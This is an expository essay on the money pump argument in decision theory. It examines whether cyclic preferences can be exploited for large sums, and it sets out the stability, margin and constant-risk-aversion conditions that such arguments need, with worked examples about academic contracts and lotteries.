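# Stability of preferences under small uniform improvements and the money pump argument

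## The money pump and the idea of a uniform improvement

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for something she could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use it to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. They reason that if a person's preferences can lead her to such a loss without bad luck or false beliefs, something is wrong with the preferences. They usually apply the argument to preference cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

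One trip around a money pump may cost very little. To turn this small loss into a large one, the argument must also assume that the person's preferences stay the same when every option gets worse by the same amount. The best-known version of the story leaves this assumption unstated.

### Three contracts

The standard example dates from 1955 and concerns academic jobs. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it roughly as follows. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The candidate prefers A to B, because the higher rank is worth more to her than $500, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. If ≻ means "is preferred to",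 her preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

The dean now sells her what she prefers. She pays $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She is back to the full professorship she started with, but has $60 less. The dean has given up nothing and can offer her contract C again.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the original story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In their version, a "Mr. S." starts, in effect, from the assistant professorship. He pays his department head $25 for the associate post and $25 more for the full professorship, and the story breaks off as the department head begins to ask for a third payment. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*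 traces the basic idea back to Frank Ramsey, who remarked in the 1920s that if someone's behaviour violated the axioms of probability and preference, a "cunning better" could set up bets on which that person would lose whatever happened.

Readers disagree about whether the 1955 paper was meant to show exploitation at all. Its stated argument comes before the bribes, and no money changes hands in it. The three authors propose that a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other. For each of the three jobs, there is another that Mr. S. prefers, so his preferences cannot guide a choice among them. The authors then add the bribes to make the point vivid. Gustafsson doubts that they meant Mr. S. to end up paying for what he could have kept, and Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that the bribes illustrate an irrationality that would be there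 without them. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, instead cites the paper for the orthodox view that cycles are irrational because other people can exploit them. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, also treats the passage as the first appearance of the money pump argument.

The ending of the story gives the doubters some support. When it breaks off, Mr. S. is $50 poorer but has not returned to the job he started from, which is odd if his return was the point. Still, the department head's trailing "provided . . ." leaves little doubt about what he has in mind. The disagreement is of more than historical interest, because if the fault in a cycle is that it leaves no best option, the money Mr. S. loses is irrelevant.

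### Some vocabulary

Someone strictly prefers X to Y when she ranks X above Y, as the candidate ranks A above B. She is indifferent between them when she ranks them level, as most people do with two $20 notes. "At least as preferred" covers both cases.

Many choices involve chance, so the theory has to cover more than job contracts. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the person cares about, and a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails is a prospect. A signed contract for a full professorship, if nothing else is uncertain, is a sure prospect because it has only one possible outcome. People usually care about money they have already spent, so a final outcome usually includes it, which will matter below.

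A cycle of strict preferences violates transitivity, the condition that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. Preferences can also violate transitivity without such a cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference that a single lump of sugar makes. She may be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but still prefer three lumps to one. Her preferences are intransitive, but she has no cycle of strict preferences, so the dean's method does not obviously work on her. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that the classic argument does not cover these other kinds of intransitivity and so does not defend transitivity as a whole.

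Independence is the condition that a preference between two risky prospects stays the same when each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third prospect. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water, since the two tosses differ only in whether heads gives tea or coffee.

Gustafsson calls a version of a prospect a souring if it is certainly worse in one respect the person cares about and otherwise the same. Contract A with a $20 bribe attached is a souring of contract A, usually written A⁻. A sweetening is the reverse. The difference need not be money, and Gustafsson notes that a person who does not care about having more money does nothing irrational by giving it away. Money is a convenient example because it comes in small units and an exploiter can collect it. The dean relies on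 the candidate having some margin, an amount she could pay for the contract she prefers and still prefer it. If she prefers A to B but would not pay even a cent to get A instead, he cannot charge her for the swap.

### Expected utility theory in outline

Transitivity and independence both belong to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. According to the theory, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that a rational person finds prospect X at least as good as prospect Y exactly when

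Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in X and the sums run over all possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives as an example a lottery with three possible prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. Its average payout is $180. For someone whose utility is the square root of the dollars she receives, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 14.14 + 0.3 × 17.32, or about 13.02, which is the utility of roughly $170 for certain. She would therefore take a sure $175 over the lottery, and the theory finds no fault with her. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that preferences have this form if they satisfy four axioms. Two are transitivity and independence. Completeness requires the person to be able to rank any two prospects, which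 is a lot to ask; Davidson and colleagues wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome be infinitely better or worse than another. Cyclic preferences cannot fit the theory, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). Money pump arguments are one attempt to explain why anyone should obey the axioms in the first place.

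### Uniform improvements and uniform charges

The four axioms don't cover what happens when a person becomes a little richer or poorer, so we need the idea of a uniform improvement, which adds the same sum to every possible outcome of every option under comparison. A uniform charge subtracts the same sum from every outcome. If the university raises all three salaries by $100, the candidate chooses among posts at $5,100, $5,600 and $6,100, and the gaps between them are unchanged. For prospects, we add the sum to each branch. If someone is choosing between the coin toss for $100 and a sure $40, a uniform improvement of $10 gives her a choice between a toss that pays $110 or $10 and a sure $50. A souring, by contrast, makes one option worse and leaves the other options unchanged.

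Preferences are stable under uniform improvements if, whenever someone prefers X to Y, she also prefers X plus a sum to Y plus the same sum. Gustafsson calls such preferences "robust under a uniform monetary sweetening". Stability can fail because what a difference between options is worth to someone can depend on how much she has. It seems plausible because adding the same sum to each option leaves the differences between them unchanged.

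The word "stable" has another use in this literature. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call preferences stable when the person does not change her mind during the trades. Stability under uniform improvements can fail even if she never changes her mind. Her fixed ranking of jobs combined with sums of money may place the full professorship above the associate post when she has paid nothing, and below it when she has paid several thousand dollars for either.

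### The step the story skips

In the dean's office, the candidate states preferences among three contracts with no payments attached. But in each trade, she compares one contract and the total she has paid so far with another contract and a total $20 higher.

| Trade | Preference needed in the first round | Preference needed in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C − $20 ≻ A | C − $80 ≻ A − $60 |
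| C for B | B − $40 ≻ C − $20 | B − $100 ≻ C − $80 |
| B for A | A − $60 ≻ B − $40 | A − $120 ≻ B − $100 |

Only the first comparison involves a contract with no payment attached. Rabinowicz writes out a chain of this kind for a single round, which shows that even one trip around the cycle requires more than A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The second round requires still more. Each preference in the right-hand column is the one to its left with $60 subtracted from both sides. The right-hand column follows from the left if we assume stability, applied here to a uniform charge. Without that assumption, a candidate who has gone around once may keep her professorship and stop trading.

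This is easy to miss because the story keeps using the letter A for the full professorship however much the candidate has paid. Elsewhere, Davidson and colleagues answered the objection that people's valuations shift with time by saying that an alternative at one time is a different alternative from the same thing later. By that standard, the full professorship after paying $60 is also a different alternative from A, so a preference for C over A doesn't settle how the candidate ranks it against C.

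Later authors state the assumption explicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the pump with a stamp collector who pays 10 cents a swap and, after two rounds, has paid 60 cents to end up with the stamp she started with. It then lists the argument's assumptions, including that some further payment for a preferred stamp is always worth making, however much the collector has already paid. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz specify an amount, assuming that however much two neighbouring options in the cycle might cost, the person still prefers the better one as long as it costs only a cent more than the other.

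How believable this is depends on how long the pump runs. A loss of $60 is unlikely to change how a professor weighs rank against salary. But suppose the dean keeps going, and suppose that the first year's salary is all the money the candidate has. After 245 trades she has paid $4,900 and holds contract B, which leaves her $600 to live on for the year. The dean offers the full professorship for another $20. If she accepts, she will have the better title and $80. Someone who would gladly have given up $500 for the title at the start may well refuse now, and it is hard to see what is irrational about the refusal. The pump has taken a great deal from her, but it has stopped. (The story also has her take each offer as it comes; a candidate who looked ahead might have refused much earlier, and a convincing pump has to deal with that as well.)

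This leaves three questions. The first is whether rational preferences must be stable under uniform improvements, or whether a perfectly rational person may prefer rank to $500 when she is comfortable and $500 to rank when she is poor. The second is which money pump arguments need stability at all, since a pump that takes a single payment and stops does not depend on what she would prefer after two hundred payments. The third, which is partly a matter of arithmetic, is whether small payments can add up to any sum. Payments of $20 can, if she never stops making them. But if she will pay $20 the first time, $10 the next, and half the previous amount each time after that, she can go on paying forever and the dean will never collect more than $40.

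## Stating the assumption exactly

The candidate whose payments halve each time will always pay something for the next contract, but there is no single amount that she would pay every time. The dean can take any sum he likes only if there is such an amount. Writers on money pumps rely on three conditions that are easy to confuse. Let X and Y be any two prospects, and let X − d be X with a charge of d dollars on every possible outcome.

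- Margin: if X ≻ Y, then X − d ≻ Y for some d greater than zero.
- Stability under charges: if X ≻ Y, then X − c ≻ Y − c for every charge c.
- Fixed margin: if X ≻ Y, then there is some d greater than zero such that X − c − d ≻ Y − c for every charge c.

Gustafsson calls the margin condition Unidimensional Continuity of Preference and credits it to Sven Ove Hansson (1993). His version covers sourings of every kind: if X ≻ Y, then X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y for some souring X⁻. The condition differs from the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns mixing prospects by probability.

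Rabinowicz points out that "X − d" is shorthand for a pair, the option X and the sum paid d, rather than a literal subtraction of money from an option. Anyone who uses this shorthand also assumes that only the total paid matters, so that paying $20 and then $1,000 leaves a person in the same position as paying $1,000 and then $20. The notation therefore doesn't fit someone who resents each new payment more than the last.

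### From a margin to a fixed margin

Margin and stability under charges together imply a fixed margin. The proof is short.

1. Suppose X ≻ Y. By the margin condition, X − d ≻ Y for some d greater than zero.
2. X − d is itself a prospect, so stability applies to the pair X − d and Y. For every charge c, therefore, (X − d) − c ≻ Y − c.
3. Since only the total charge matters, X − c − d ≻ Y − c.

We chose d before c, so the same d works for every c. If the candidate would pay $20 to have A rather than B, then A − $1,020 ≻ B − $1,000 and A − $1,000,020 ≻ B − $1,000,000. Anyone who accepts stability without limit has to accept comparisons like the last one, where the candidate is a million dollars poorer either way and would still pay $20 for the title.

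The converse very nearly holds. A fixed margin implies an ordinary margin, since c can be zero. It also implies stability, if we can infer X − c ≻ Y − c from X − c ≻ X − c − d and X − c − d ≻ Y − c. This inference is a small piece of transitivity that hardly anyone would dispute, but anyone who uses it in an argument for transitivity should say so.

Step 2 applies stability to two options with different prices, since X − d costs d dollars and Y costs nothing. Stability sounds more modest if we apply it only to options with the same price, so that someone who prefers A to B when both are free also prefers A to B when both cost $1,000. Dougherty (2014) applies it this way in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, using the example of an ice cream buyer called Jones. Jones prefers vanilla to chocolate "irrespective of her other holdings", so Dougherty infers that she prefers vanilla minus a payment to chocolate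 minus the same payment.

The modest form does not guarantee a fixed margin, even for someone who would pay a little extra for A at every price. Suppose having A rather than B is worth $100 to the candidate at the start, and this amount halves with every $500 she pays.

| Already paid for either contract | Most she would add to have A rather than B |
|---|---|
| $0 | $100 |
| $500 | $50 |
| $1,000 | $25 |
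| $2,500 | $3.13 |
| $5,000 | about 10 cents |
| $7,000 | about 0.6 cents |

She prefers A to B at every common price, and at every common price she has some margin. But if we name a fixed amount, even one cent, she will refuse to pay it once she has paid enough already. The proof breaks down at step 2. She prefers A − $60 to B, because $60 is less than $100. Take another $500 from each side, and she has to choose between A − $560 and B − $500. The title is now worth only $50 to her, so she prefers B − $500. Her preferences are stable for options at the same price and unstable for options at different prices. (Payments that shrink can still add up to a large sum, depending on how fast they shrink.)

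The amount d can also differ from one trade to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by George Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its nicer red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its nicer green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its nicer blue ball. In each comparison, she likes the other two colours equally well in both boxes. Each preference depends on a different colour, so we have no reason to expect the margins to match. She might pay 50 cents for the nicer red, 5 cents for the nicer green and 10 cents for the nicer blue.

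A dealer could charge her those three prices and make 65 cents a round, or he could charge 5 cents for every swap and make 15. The flat price is simpler, and he can always base it on the smallest margin, since a finite cycle has one. But unlike separate prices, it works only if someone who would pay 50 cents for box 1 would also pay 5, which is the same small piece of transitivity as before.

### How the published versions word it

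Rabinowicz's version concerns an exploiter who repeats every offer that the agent refuses. Rabinowicz assumes that the small payment for each trade would never reverse the agent's preference, however many payments the agent has already made. Taken literally, "never reverse" would allow a preference to become indifference, but the inequalities he writes are all strict. He needs the assumption for a proof that works backwards from the last offer. At every stage, the agent compares one option after some number of payments with the next option in the cycle after one more payment, and he must prefer the second whatever that number is. This is the fixed margin condition, with the same amount for every trade. Rabinowicz needs it only when the total already paid is a whole multiple of the payment, since no other total can arise.

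Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also state a fixed margin and give its size. They first suppose that the preferences in the cycle are "robust when it comes to small differences in money", which by itself could mean any of the three conditions. Their next sentence makes this exact by specifying an extra cent for the better of two neighbouring options. This is stronger than the general condition in one respect, because someone with a fixed margin of half a cent would fail it, but weaker in another, because it covers only neighbours in the cycle. It is probably the best of the published wordings for showing that a pump can take a large sum, since it assumes very little beyond what a long pump uses.

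Gustafsson's later wording, that preferences are robust under a uniform monetary sweetening, is a statement of stability. The sweetening, "for instance, a penny", is a gift that comes with both options, and by repeating it we can reach any whole number of pennies. It differs from the cent in the 2020 paper, which is the extra price of the better option. The wording includes no margin, so the margin has to come from his separate requirement of Unidimensional Continuity. The two together give a fixed margin only if "your preferences" includes preferences between options at different prices, such as A⁻ ≻ B. That is the natural reading, but if the phrase covers only A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, we get the modest form of stability and no fixed margin.

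The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a weaker condition for the argument than any of these. It requires that some further payment is always worth making, whatever has gone before. This means there must be a margin at every level of payment, but the margin can depend on the level. The candidate in the table above meets this condition for A and B. The stamp collector in the entry, however, pays 10 cents for every swap without end, which requires a fixed margin of at least 10 cents.

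Dougherty's argument has a similar gap. In his retelling of the standard pump, Jones pays only for the first of the three swaps in each round, and the ice cream seller lets her choose any price above zero. Dougherty concludes that a large but finite number of rounds would cost her all her money. But if she pays a dollar in the first round and halves the price in each later round, the seller will never get more than $2 from her. The conclusion follows if the seller sets a minimum price and Jones is always willing to pay it.

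Dougherty is more careful about an assumption in his own improved pump. Jones starts with a pint of each flavour, so the pump works only if her ranking of single pints stays the same however much ice cream she has. He admits the pump does not work on Smith, whose preferences among single pints are cyclic but who has no cycle once she holds two or more pints. He finds this unsatisfying, because Smith seems irrational too. Pumps that take large sums also fail on anyone whose preferences are cyclic until she has lost $1,000 and transitive from then on.

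### Improvements and charges

Gustafsson states the assumption for people who receive money, but a money pump takes money away. Whether preferences that are stable under improvements are also stable under charges depends on what else is true of those preferences.

Stability under improvements implies stability under charges if the agent's preferences are complete and her weak preferences are stable too, so that whenever X is at least as preferred as Y, X plus a sum is at least as preferred as Y plus the same sum. Suppose that X ≻ Y, but that she does not prefer X − c to Y − c for some charge c. Since her preferences are complete, Y − c is at least as preferred as X − c. By the stability of her weak preferences, we can add c to both sides, so Y is at least as preferred as X. This contradicts X ≻ Y, so no charge can destroy the preference. The same reasoning in reverse shows that stability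 under charges implies stability under improvements.

The result can fail if we drop the part of the assumption about weak preference. Suppose an applicant always wants the better-paid job. Between jobs with equal pay, she prefers the higher rank if the pay is above $5,000, and otherwise she does not care about rank. Raising the pay of both jobs by the same amount never removes a strict preference, so her strict preferences are stable under improvements. They are not stable under charges, because cutting the pay of both jobs from $5,100 to $4,900 makes her indifferent between the ranks. Her weak preferences are not stable under improvements, because the lower-ranked job is at least as good to her when both jobs pay $4,900 but not when both pay $5,100.

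This applicant is peculiar in that she would not give up a cent for rank. If we require a margin, we exclude her, and then completeness and the stability of strict preference are enough. Suppose that X − d ≻ Y. The person cannot prefer Y − c to X − d − c, because if she did, adding c to both would make her prefer Y to X − d. By completeness, then, X − d − c is at least as preferred as Y − c. And she prefers X − c to X − d − c, since it is the same thing for d dollars less, so she also prefers X − c to Y − c. (The last step uses a little transitivity again.)

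Incomplete preferences are harder to deal with. Gustafsson distinguishes indifference between an apple and an orange from a preferential gap, his term for being unable to compare them. Indifference usually ends when we make one option slightly worse, whereas a gap remains after at least some such small changes.

Suppose a traveller would pay up to $500 extra to visit Austin rather than Boston, as long as she has more than $1,000 left afterwards. If both trips would leave her with less than that, she cannot rank them. Giving her more money never disturbs a preference she already has. But if we raise the price of both trips enough, she can no longer rank them. She has a margin wherever she has a preference, so the margin condition does not prevent this.

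This matters for Gustafsson's version because his argument against cycles does not assume completeness, which he defends separately with a different pump. If he had to convert improvements into charges to take a large sum, he would have to assume completeness. Starting with a richer victim avoids this. If the candidate's preferences, including those such as A − $20 ≻ B, are stable under improvements, then her cycle among the three contracts reappears among A + $1,000,000, B + $1,000,000 and C + $1,000,000. The dean can run his pump on someone who holds contract A and an extra million, and she can lose the whole million without ever being poorer than the original candidate was with A alone.

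Having extra money can end a cycle of preferences, as running out of money can, even though stability might seem easier to believe in the first case. The candidate prefers C to A because $1,000 in salary outweighs the difference in rank, but she may no longer think it does if she has a million dollars in the bank.

### Is there always something small enough to pay?

The margin condition requires that she would pay some amount, however small, for what she prefers. It looks the most harmless of the three conditions, but the forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that there may be no payment small enough. Suppose having A rather than B is worth half a cent to someone, as is each other step in her cycle, and the smallest coin is a cent. She will choose A over B every time and keep swapping around the cycle as long as the swaps are free, but she will never pay for one.

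Gustafsson considers much the same worry. As he puts it, the margin condition would prohibit a rational person from caring only about things that come in units, such as money in its smallest denomination or the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. His reply is a probabilistic version of the condition. Write XpX⁻ for a lottery that gives X with probability p and X⁻ otherwise. Then:

If X ≻ Y, there is a souring X⁻ of X and a probability p, with 0 ≤ p < 1, such that XpX⁻ ≻ Y.

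The original condition is the special case in which p is zero. The person in the example would refuse to pay a cent for A, but she might accept A with a one-in-ten chance of having to pay a cent, which costs her a tenth of a cent on average. The exploiter gets nothing from most of these trades, but a thousand of them would bring in about a dollar, and as Gustafsson notes, he risks nothing. The proof of the fixed margin still works if we take the uniform charge from both branches of the lottery.

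The probabilistic version needs a slightly stronger assumption. A souring is certainly worse than the original, but this lottery is only possibly worse, so Gustafsson's principle that it is irrational to pay for what you could have kept for free must also cover accepting a chance of paying for it. This seems a small extension, since he elsewhere uses a principle on which replacing any of a prospect's possible results with a souring of that result makes the prospect worse.

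The forum post anticipates the lottery and objects to it too. To offer someone a lottery, we need a physical way of producing the probability. For a chance of about one in a billion, we can flip thirty coins and see whether they all land heads. But some probabilities are so small that nobody could flip enough coins to produce them, and even the smallest chance we can produce might be enough to overturn the person's preference. In the discussion, someone suggests that a lottery ticket would do for practical purposes, and the reply is that only the agent can decide what it prefers.

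This seems right about what a dean can do in his office, but it is less damaging to the condition itself. Gustafsson requires the soured option only to be possible, and he holds that preferences are irrational if they would force a person into irrational conduct in even one possible situation, however unlikely. On that view, a shortage of coins doesn't matter. Swapping also takes time and effort, so a person who minds losing a moment of her time already loses something she cares about when she goes around the cycle for free.

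A more serious difficulty arises even if there is no smallest unit. The applicant who uses rank only to break ties between equally paid jobs prefers the higher rank, but not by any margin. She takes the lower-ranked job if the higher-ranked one pays a cent less, or even if it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of paying a cent less. She therefore violates the probabilistic condition as well as the original one, and Gustafsson has to call her irrational for that reason alone, before anyone offers her a trade. He supports the condition on the grounds that a strict preference must come with some margin, but she seems to be a counterexample, and it is hard to say what mistake she is making.

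If someone had a whole cycle of preferences like hers, no pump that charges money would work on them. The post concludes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one who is indifferent among the three options, and that people can violate the axioms only where it doesn't matter. That is probably fair where money is concerned. But the money pump argument is supposed to show that every cycle is irrational, and it doesn't show this for cycles that cost the agent no money.

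A smallest unit of money would also help the exploiter in one way. When all payments are in whole cents, anyone who is always willing to pay something is always willing to pay at least a cent. The weaker condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then becomes as strong as the fixed cent that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume, because payments cannot shrink below a cent. If Jones has $50, she will lose all of it within 5,000 rounds, even though she names her own price. The candidate in the table would stop after paying about $6,650, because her margin would then be below a cent and she would refuse to pay anything to have A rather than B.

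## Checking whether given preferences are stable

A candidate who cares less about rank as her money runs out has unstable preferences, but so does almost anyone who worries less about small bets as she gets richer. Such a person can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory even if one extra cent can reverse one of her preferences.

### A choice that turns on one cent

Suppose someone's utility is the natural logarithm of her total wealth, so that each doubling of her wealth adds the same amount of utility. She has w dollars. She can keep them, or she can accept a coin toss that costs her $50 on tails and pays her $90 on heads. She prefers the toss exactly when

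½ ln(w − 50) + ½ ln(w + 90) > ln w.

Doubling both sides and removing the logarithms gives (w − 50)(w + 90) > w², which simplifies to 40w > 4,500, or w > 112.50. If she has $112.495, she keeps her money. If one cent is added to every outcome of both options, she takes the toss, because w is now $112.505.

We can measure how much she cares by the certainty equivalent of the toss, the sure amount of wealth she finds exactly as good. Here it is the square root of (w − 50)(w + 90).

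| Wealth | Value of the toss to her, compared with keeping her money |
|---|---|
| $60 | −$21.27 |
| $100 | −$2.53 |
| $112.50 | $0 |
| $200 | +$8.57 |
| $1,000 | +$17.60 |
| $10,000 | +$19.76 |

At $112.495, the toss is worse for her than keeping her money by less than a tenth of a cent. She would not pay even a cent to avoid the toss, so a pump that charges a cent per trade could not use this preference anyway. Stronger preferences take larger changes to reverse. With $200 she clearly wants the toss, and a uniform charge of $87.50 is needed to make her indifferent.

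She isn't inconsistent, because keeping $112.495 is a different prospect from keeping $112.505. Transitivity links preferences that share an option, and independence links preferences between prospects to preferences between their mixtures. No axiom links preferences between two prospects to preferences between the same two with a cent added to each.

A person's preferences may change when we add a fixed sum of money to every outcome, even though textbooks say that we can add a constant to all her utilities without changing her preferences. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, distinguishes two things that adding a constant could mean. We could give the same outcomes new numbers, as when we switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or we could replace each outcome with a different one whose utility is higher by a fixed amount. Both leave a ranking by expected utility unchanged, at least when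 the expected utilities exist, but neither is the same as adding a fixed sum of money.

For the person with logarithmic utility, adding a fixed amount of utility to each outcome means multiplying her wealth by a fixed factor. With $100 she refuses to risk $50 to win $90, and with $200 she refuses to risk $100 to win $180. Her preferences are stable under proportional changes, which are also uniform because they multiply her wealth in every outcome by the same factor.

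### Which expected-utility agents are stable

Some people who obey expected utility theory do have preferences that are stable under every uniform improvement and charge. If we assume a smooth utility function that always rises with money, they are exactly the people whose utility is linear or exponential:

u(x) = x, or u(x) = (1 − e^(−rx))/r with r ≠ 0.

A positive r makes the person averse to risk, and a negative r makes her seek it. We can stretch these utility functions or add a constant without changing the preferences. The proof uses the converse, that two utility functions give the same preferences over gambles only if one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other.

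1. Add c to every outcome. The person now ranks the original gambles by the expected value of u(x + c). If her preferences are stable, this ranking is the same as before, so u(x + c) = a·u(x) + b for some a greater than zero. Here a and b can depend on c but not on x.
2. Differentiate with respect to x to get u′(x + c) = a·u′(x). Setting x to zero shows that a = u′(c)/u′(0).
3. Write g(x) for u′(x)/u′(0). The equation in step 2 becomes g(x + c) = g(x)·g(c), and the only continuous functions of this kind that are always positive have the form e^(−rx).
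4. So u′(x) is proportional to e^(−rx). Integrating gives a linear function if r is zero and an exponential function otherwise.

Conversely, exponential and linear utilities give stable preferences. Adding c to every outcome multiplies each e^(−rx) by the same positive number, e^(−rc), so the order of two expected utilities does not change. In the linear case, it raises both expected utilities by c, which also preserves their order.

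One can also quickly test a given utility function by computing −u″(x)/u′(x), which economists call absolute risk aversion. It equals r for exponential utility, zero for linear utility, and 1/x for logarithmic utility. If it varies with wealth, the person's preferences are unstable somewhere. Economists therefore describe the stable agents as having constant absolute risk aversion.

Decision analysts call the same condition the delta property. Shachter and Mandelbaum (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, define it as the condition that adding a sure payment of c to any gamble raises the gamble's certainty equivalent by exactly c. This is equivalent to stability for anyone who can put a money value on every gamble. If such a person finds a gamble exactly as good as a sure $40, stability requires her to find the gamble plus $10 exactly as good as a sure $50. Conversely, if adding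 c always raises the certainty equivalent by c, then adding it to any two gambles raises both certainty equivalents equally and doesn't change her preference between the gambles.

The result is old. Bell and Fishburn (2000), in *Utility Functions for Wealth*, call the condition Pfanzagl's consistency axiom, after Pfanzagl (1959), *A general theory of measurement applications to utility*. Shachter and Mandelbaum call the theorem well known and credit it to Pratt (1964), *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, which relates a local measure of risk aversion to the premium a person would pay to avoid a risk. The name "delta property" comes from Ronald Howard's school of decision analysis. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, assumed constant risk sensitivity to plan sequences of decisions under risk.

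The condition makes calculation much easier. At any level of wealth, the toss between losing $50 and winning $90 is worth $7.99 more than keeping one's money if r = 0.005, and $2.73 less if r = 0.01. A person of this kind will pay up to the difference between two gambles' certainty equivalents to swap one for the other, so each of her preferences has a fixed margin. By contrast, the logarithmic agent with $200 would want $8.57 to give up the toss but would pay only about $8.10 to get it, because paying makes her poorer.

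But none of these agents has cyclic preferences, since expected utility theory rules them out, so the dean can't use the theorem to tell which cyclic candidates are stable. Stability makes sense without the theory, and Bell and Fishburn also work out what it implies in three rival theories, including rank-dependent utility and one that allows cyclic preferences.

A person's preferences may also be stable because of how she adds up the values of gambles. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) considers someone who values separate gambles one at a time and adds up their values to get the value of the whole. If she also obeys expected utility theory for total wealth, she must have constant absolute risk aversion. A sure payment is a gamble with only one outcome, so adding it to another gamble adds its own value. Someone who judges each of the dean's offers without considering what she has already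 paid him will behave in much the same way.

Few people who work with exponential utility seem to think it describes an ordinary investor. *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017) says that people often consider it unrealistic mainly because its absolute risk aversion is constant, and *One-switch Utility Functions and Applications* objects that linear and exponential utility both ignore how wealth affects a person's attitude to risk. A woman with r = 0.01 would refuse our coin toss whether she had $100 or $100 million.

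### Testing one step, or a few

A natural way to check for stability is to add a small sum to everything and see whether any preference changes. If none does, we know that preferences are stable for that sum and its multiples, but they may still be unstable for sums in between. Take the utility function

u(x) = x + sin(2πx)/(4π),

where x is in dollars. It always rises with money, but with a ripple that repeats every dollar. Adding a whole dollar to x adds exactly one to u(x), so no whole-dollar improvement ever changes a preference. But if this person has $10.25, she refuses an even chance of winning or losing 25 cents, and if she has $10.75, she accepts it. At $11.25 she refuses again.

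Stability for a single step d allows any utility function whose slope is e^(−rx) times a positive function that repeats every d. The repeating function doesn't affect preferences if no outcome falls between the steps. When every amount is a whole number of cents, an expected-utility agent who is stable under one-cent changes has the same preferences as someone with linear or exponential utility. The penny in Gustafsson's version of the assumption is therefore a sensible step, provided that the exploiter deals in whole pennies.

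If a utility function has no jumps, every strict preference survives small enough changes. Adding c to every outcome of X and Y changes their expected utilities gradually, so if X starts out ahead, it stays ahead as long as c is small enough. How small depends on the pair, so a single cent can matter. The logarithmic agent's preference for the toss at $200 survives a charge of $87, but at $112.51 a charge of one cent is enough to end it.

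There are 14,000 one-cent steps between $60 and $200, and only two of them affect her choice about the toss. The step up to $112.50 makes her indifferent, and the next makes her prefer the toss. Stability over the whole range requires a single step size small enough to preserve her preference in every pair, and continuity doesn't guarantee one.

Checking only the two ends of a range can also mislead us. Suppose we offer the same agent two lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays $100, $100 or $1,000, and the second pays nothing, $590 or $590. When she has $50, she prefers the first lottery because she wants to avoid getting nothing. When she has $1,000, she prefers the second because it makes a good prize more likely. When she has $10,000, she prefers the first again because its average prize is $400, compared with $393.33 for the second. Her preference switches at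 about $73 and again at about $6,832, so if we checked only $50 and $10,000, we would wrongly conclude that it was stable.

*One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk* (Bell, 1988) studies people whose preference between any two gambles switches at most once as they get richer. Bell suggests that this pattern may seem reasonable, but it doesn't follow from risk aversion that declines with wealth, and only a small class of utility functions has it. The lotteries show that the logarithm isn't in that class.

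### Two rules for the three professorships

Cyclic preferences have no utility function to examine, so we have to check the comparisons one by one. Among the dean's contracts, A has the highest rank and pays $5,000, B has the middle rank and pays $5,500, and C has the lowest rank and pays $6,000. The following two rules both produce the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

- Rule 1: take the higher rank unless the other post pays at least $900 more.
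- Rule 2: take the higher rank unless the other post pays at least 18% more.

Under Rule 1, the candidate prefers A to B and B to C because each pay gap is only $500, and she prefers C to A because that gap is $1,000. In percentage terms, which Rule 2 uses, B pays 10% more than A, C pays about 9% more than B, and C pays 20% more than A. At these salaries, the two candidates make the same choices.

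If every salary rises by $600, the gaps in dollars are still $500, $500 and $1,000, so the Rule 1 candidate keeps her cycle, as she would after any other uniform change. But C now pays $6,600 and A pays $5,600, a difference of just under 18%. The Rule 2 candidate therefore prefers A to C, and her ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C, with no cycle.

If we cut every original salary by $2,300, the posts pay $2,700, $3,200 and $3,700. B pays about 18.5% more than A, which is enough to outweigh A's higher rank, but C pays only about 15.6% more than B, which is not enough to outweigh B's. The Rule 2 candidate now ranks the posts B ≻ C ≻ A, so again there is no cycle. We can find every salary change at which her preferences change by setting each pay ratio equal to 1.18.

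| Salary for A, with B paying $500 more and C $1,000 more | Preferences under Rule 2 |
|---|---|
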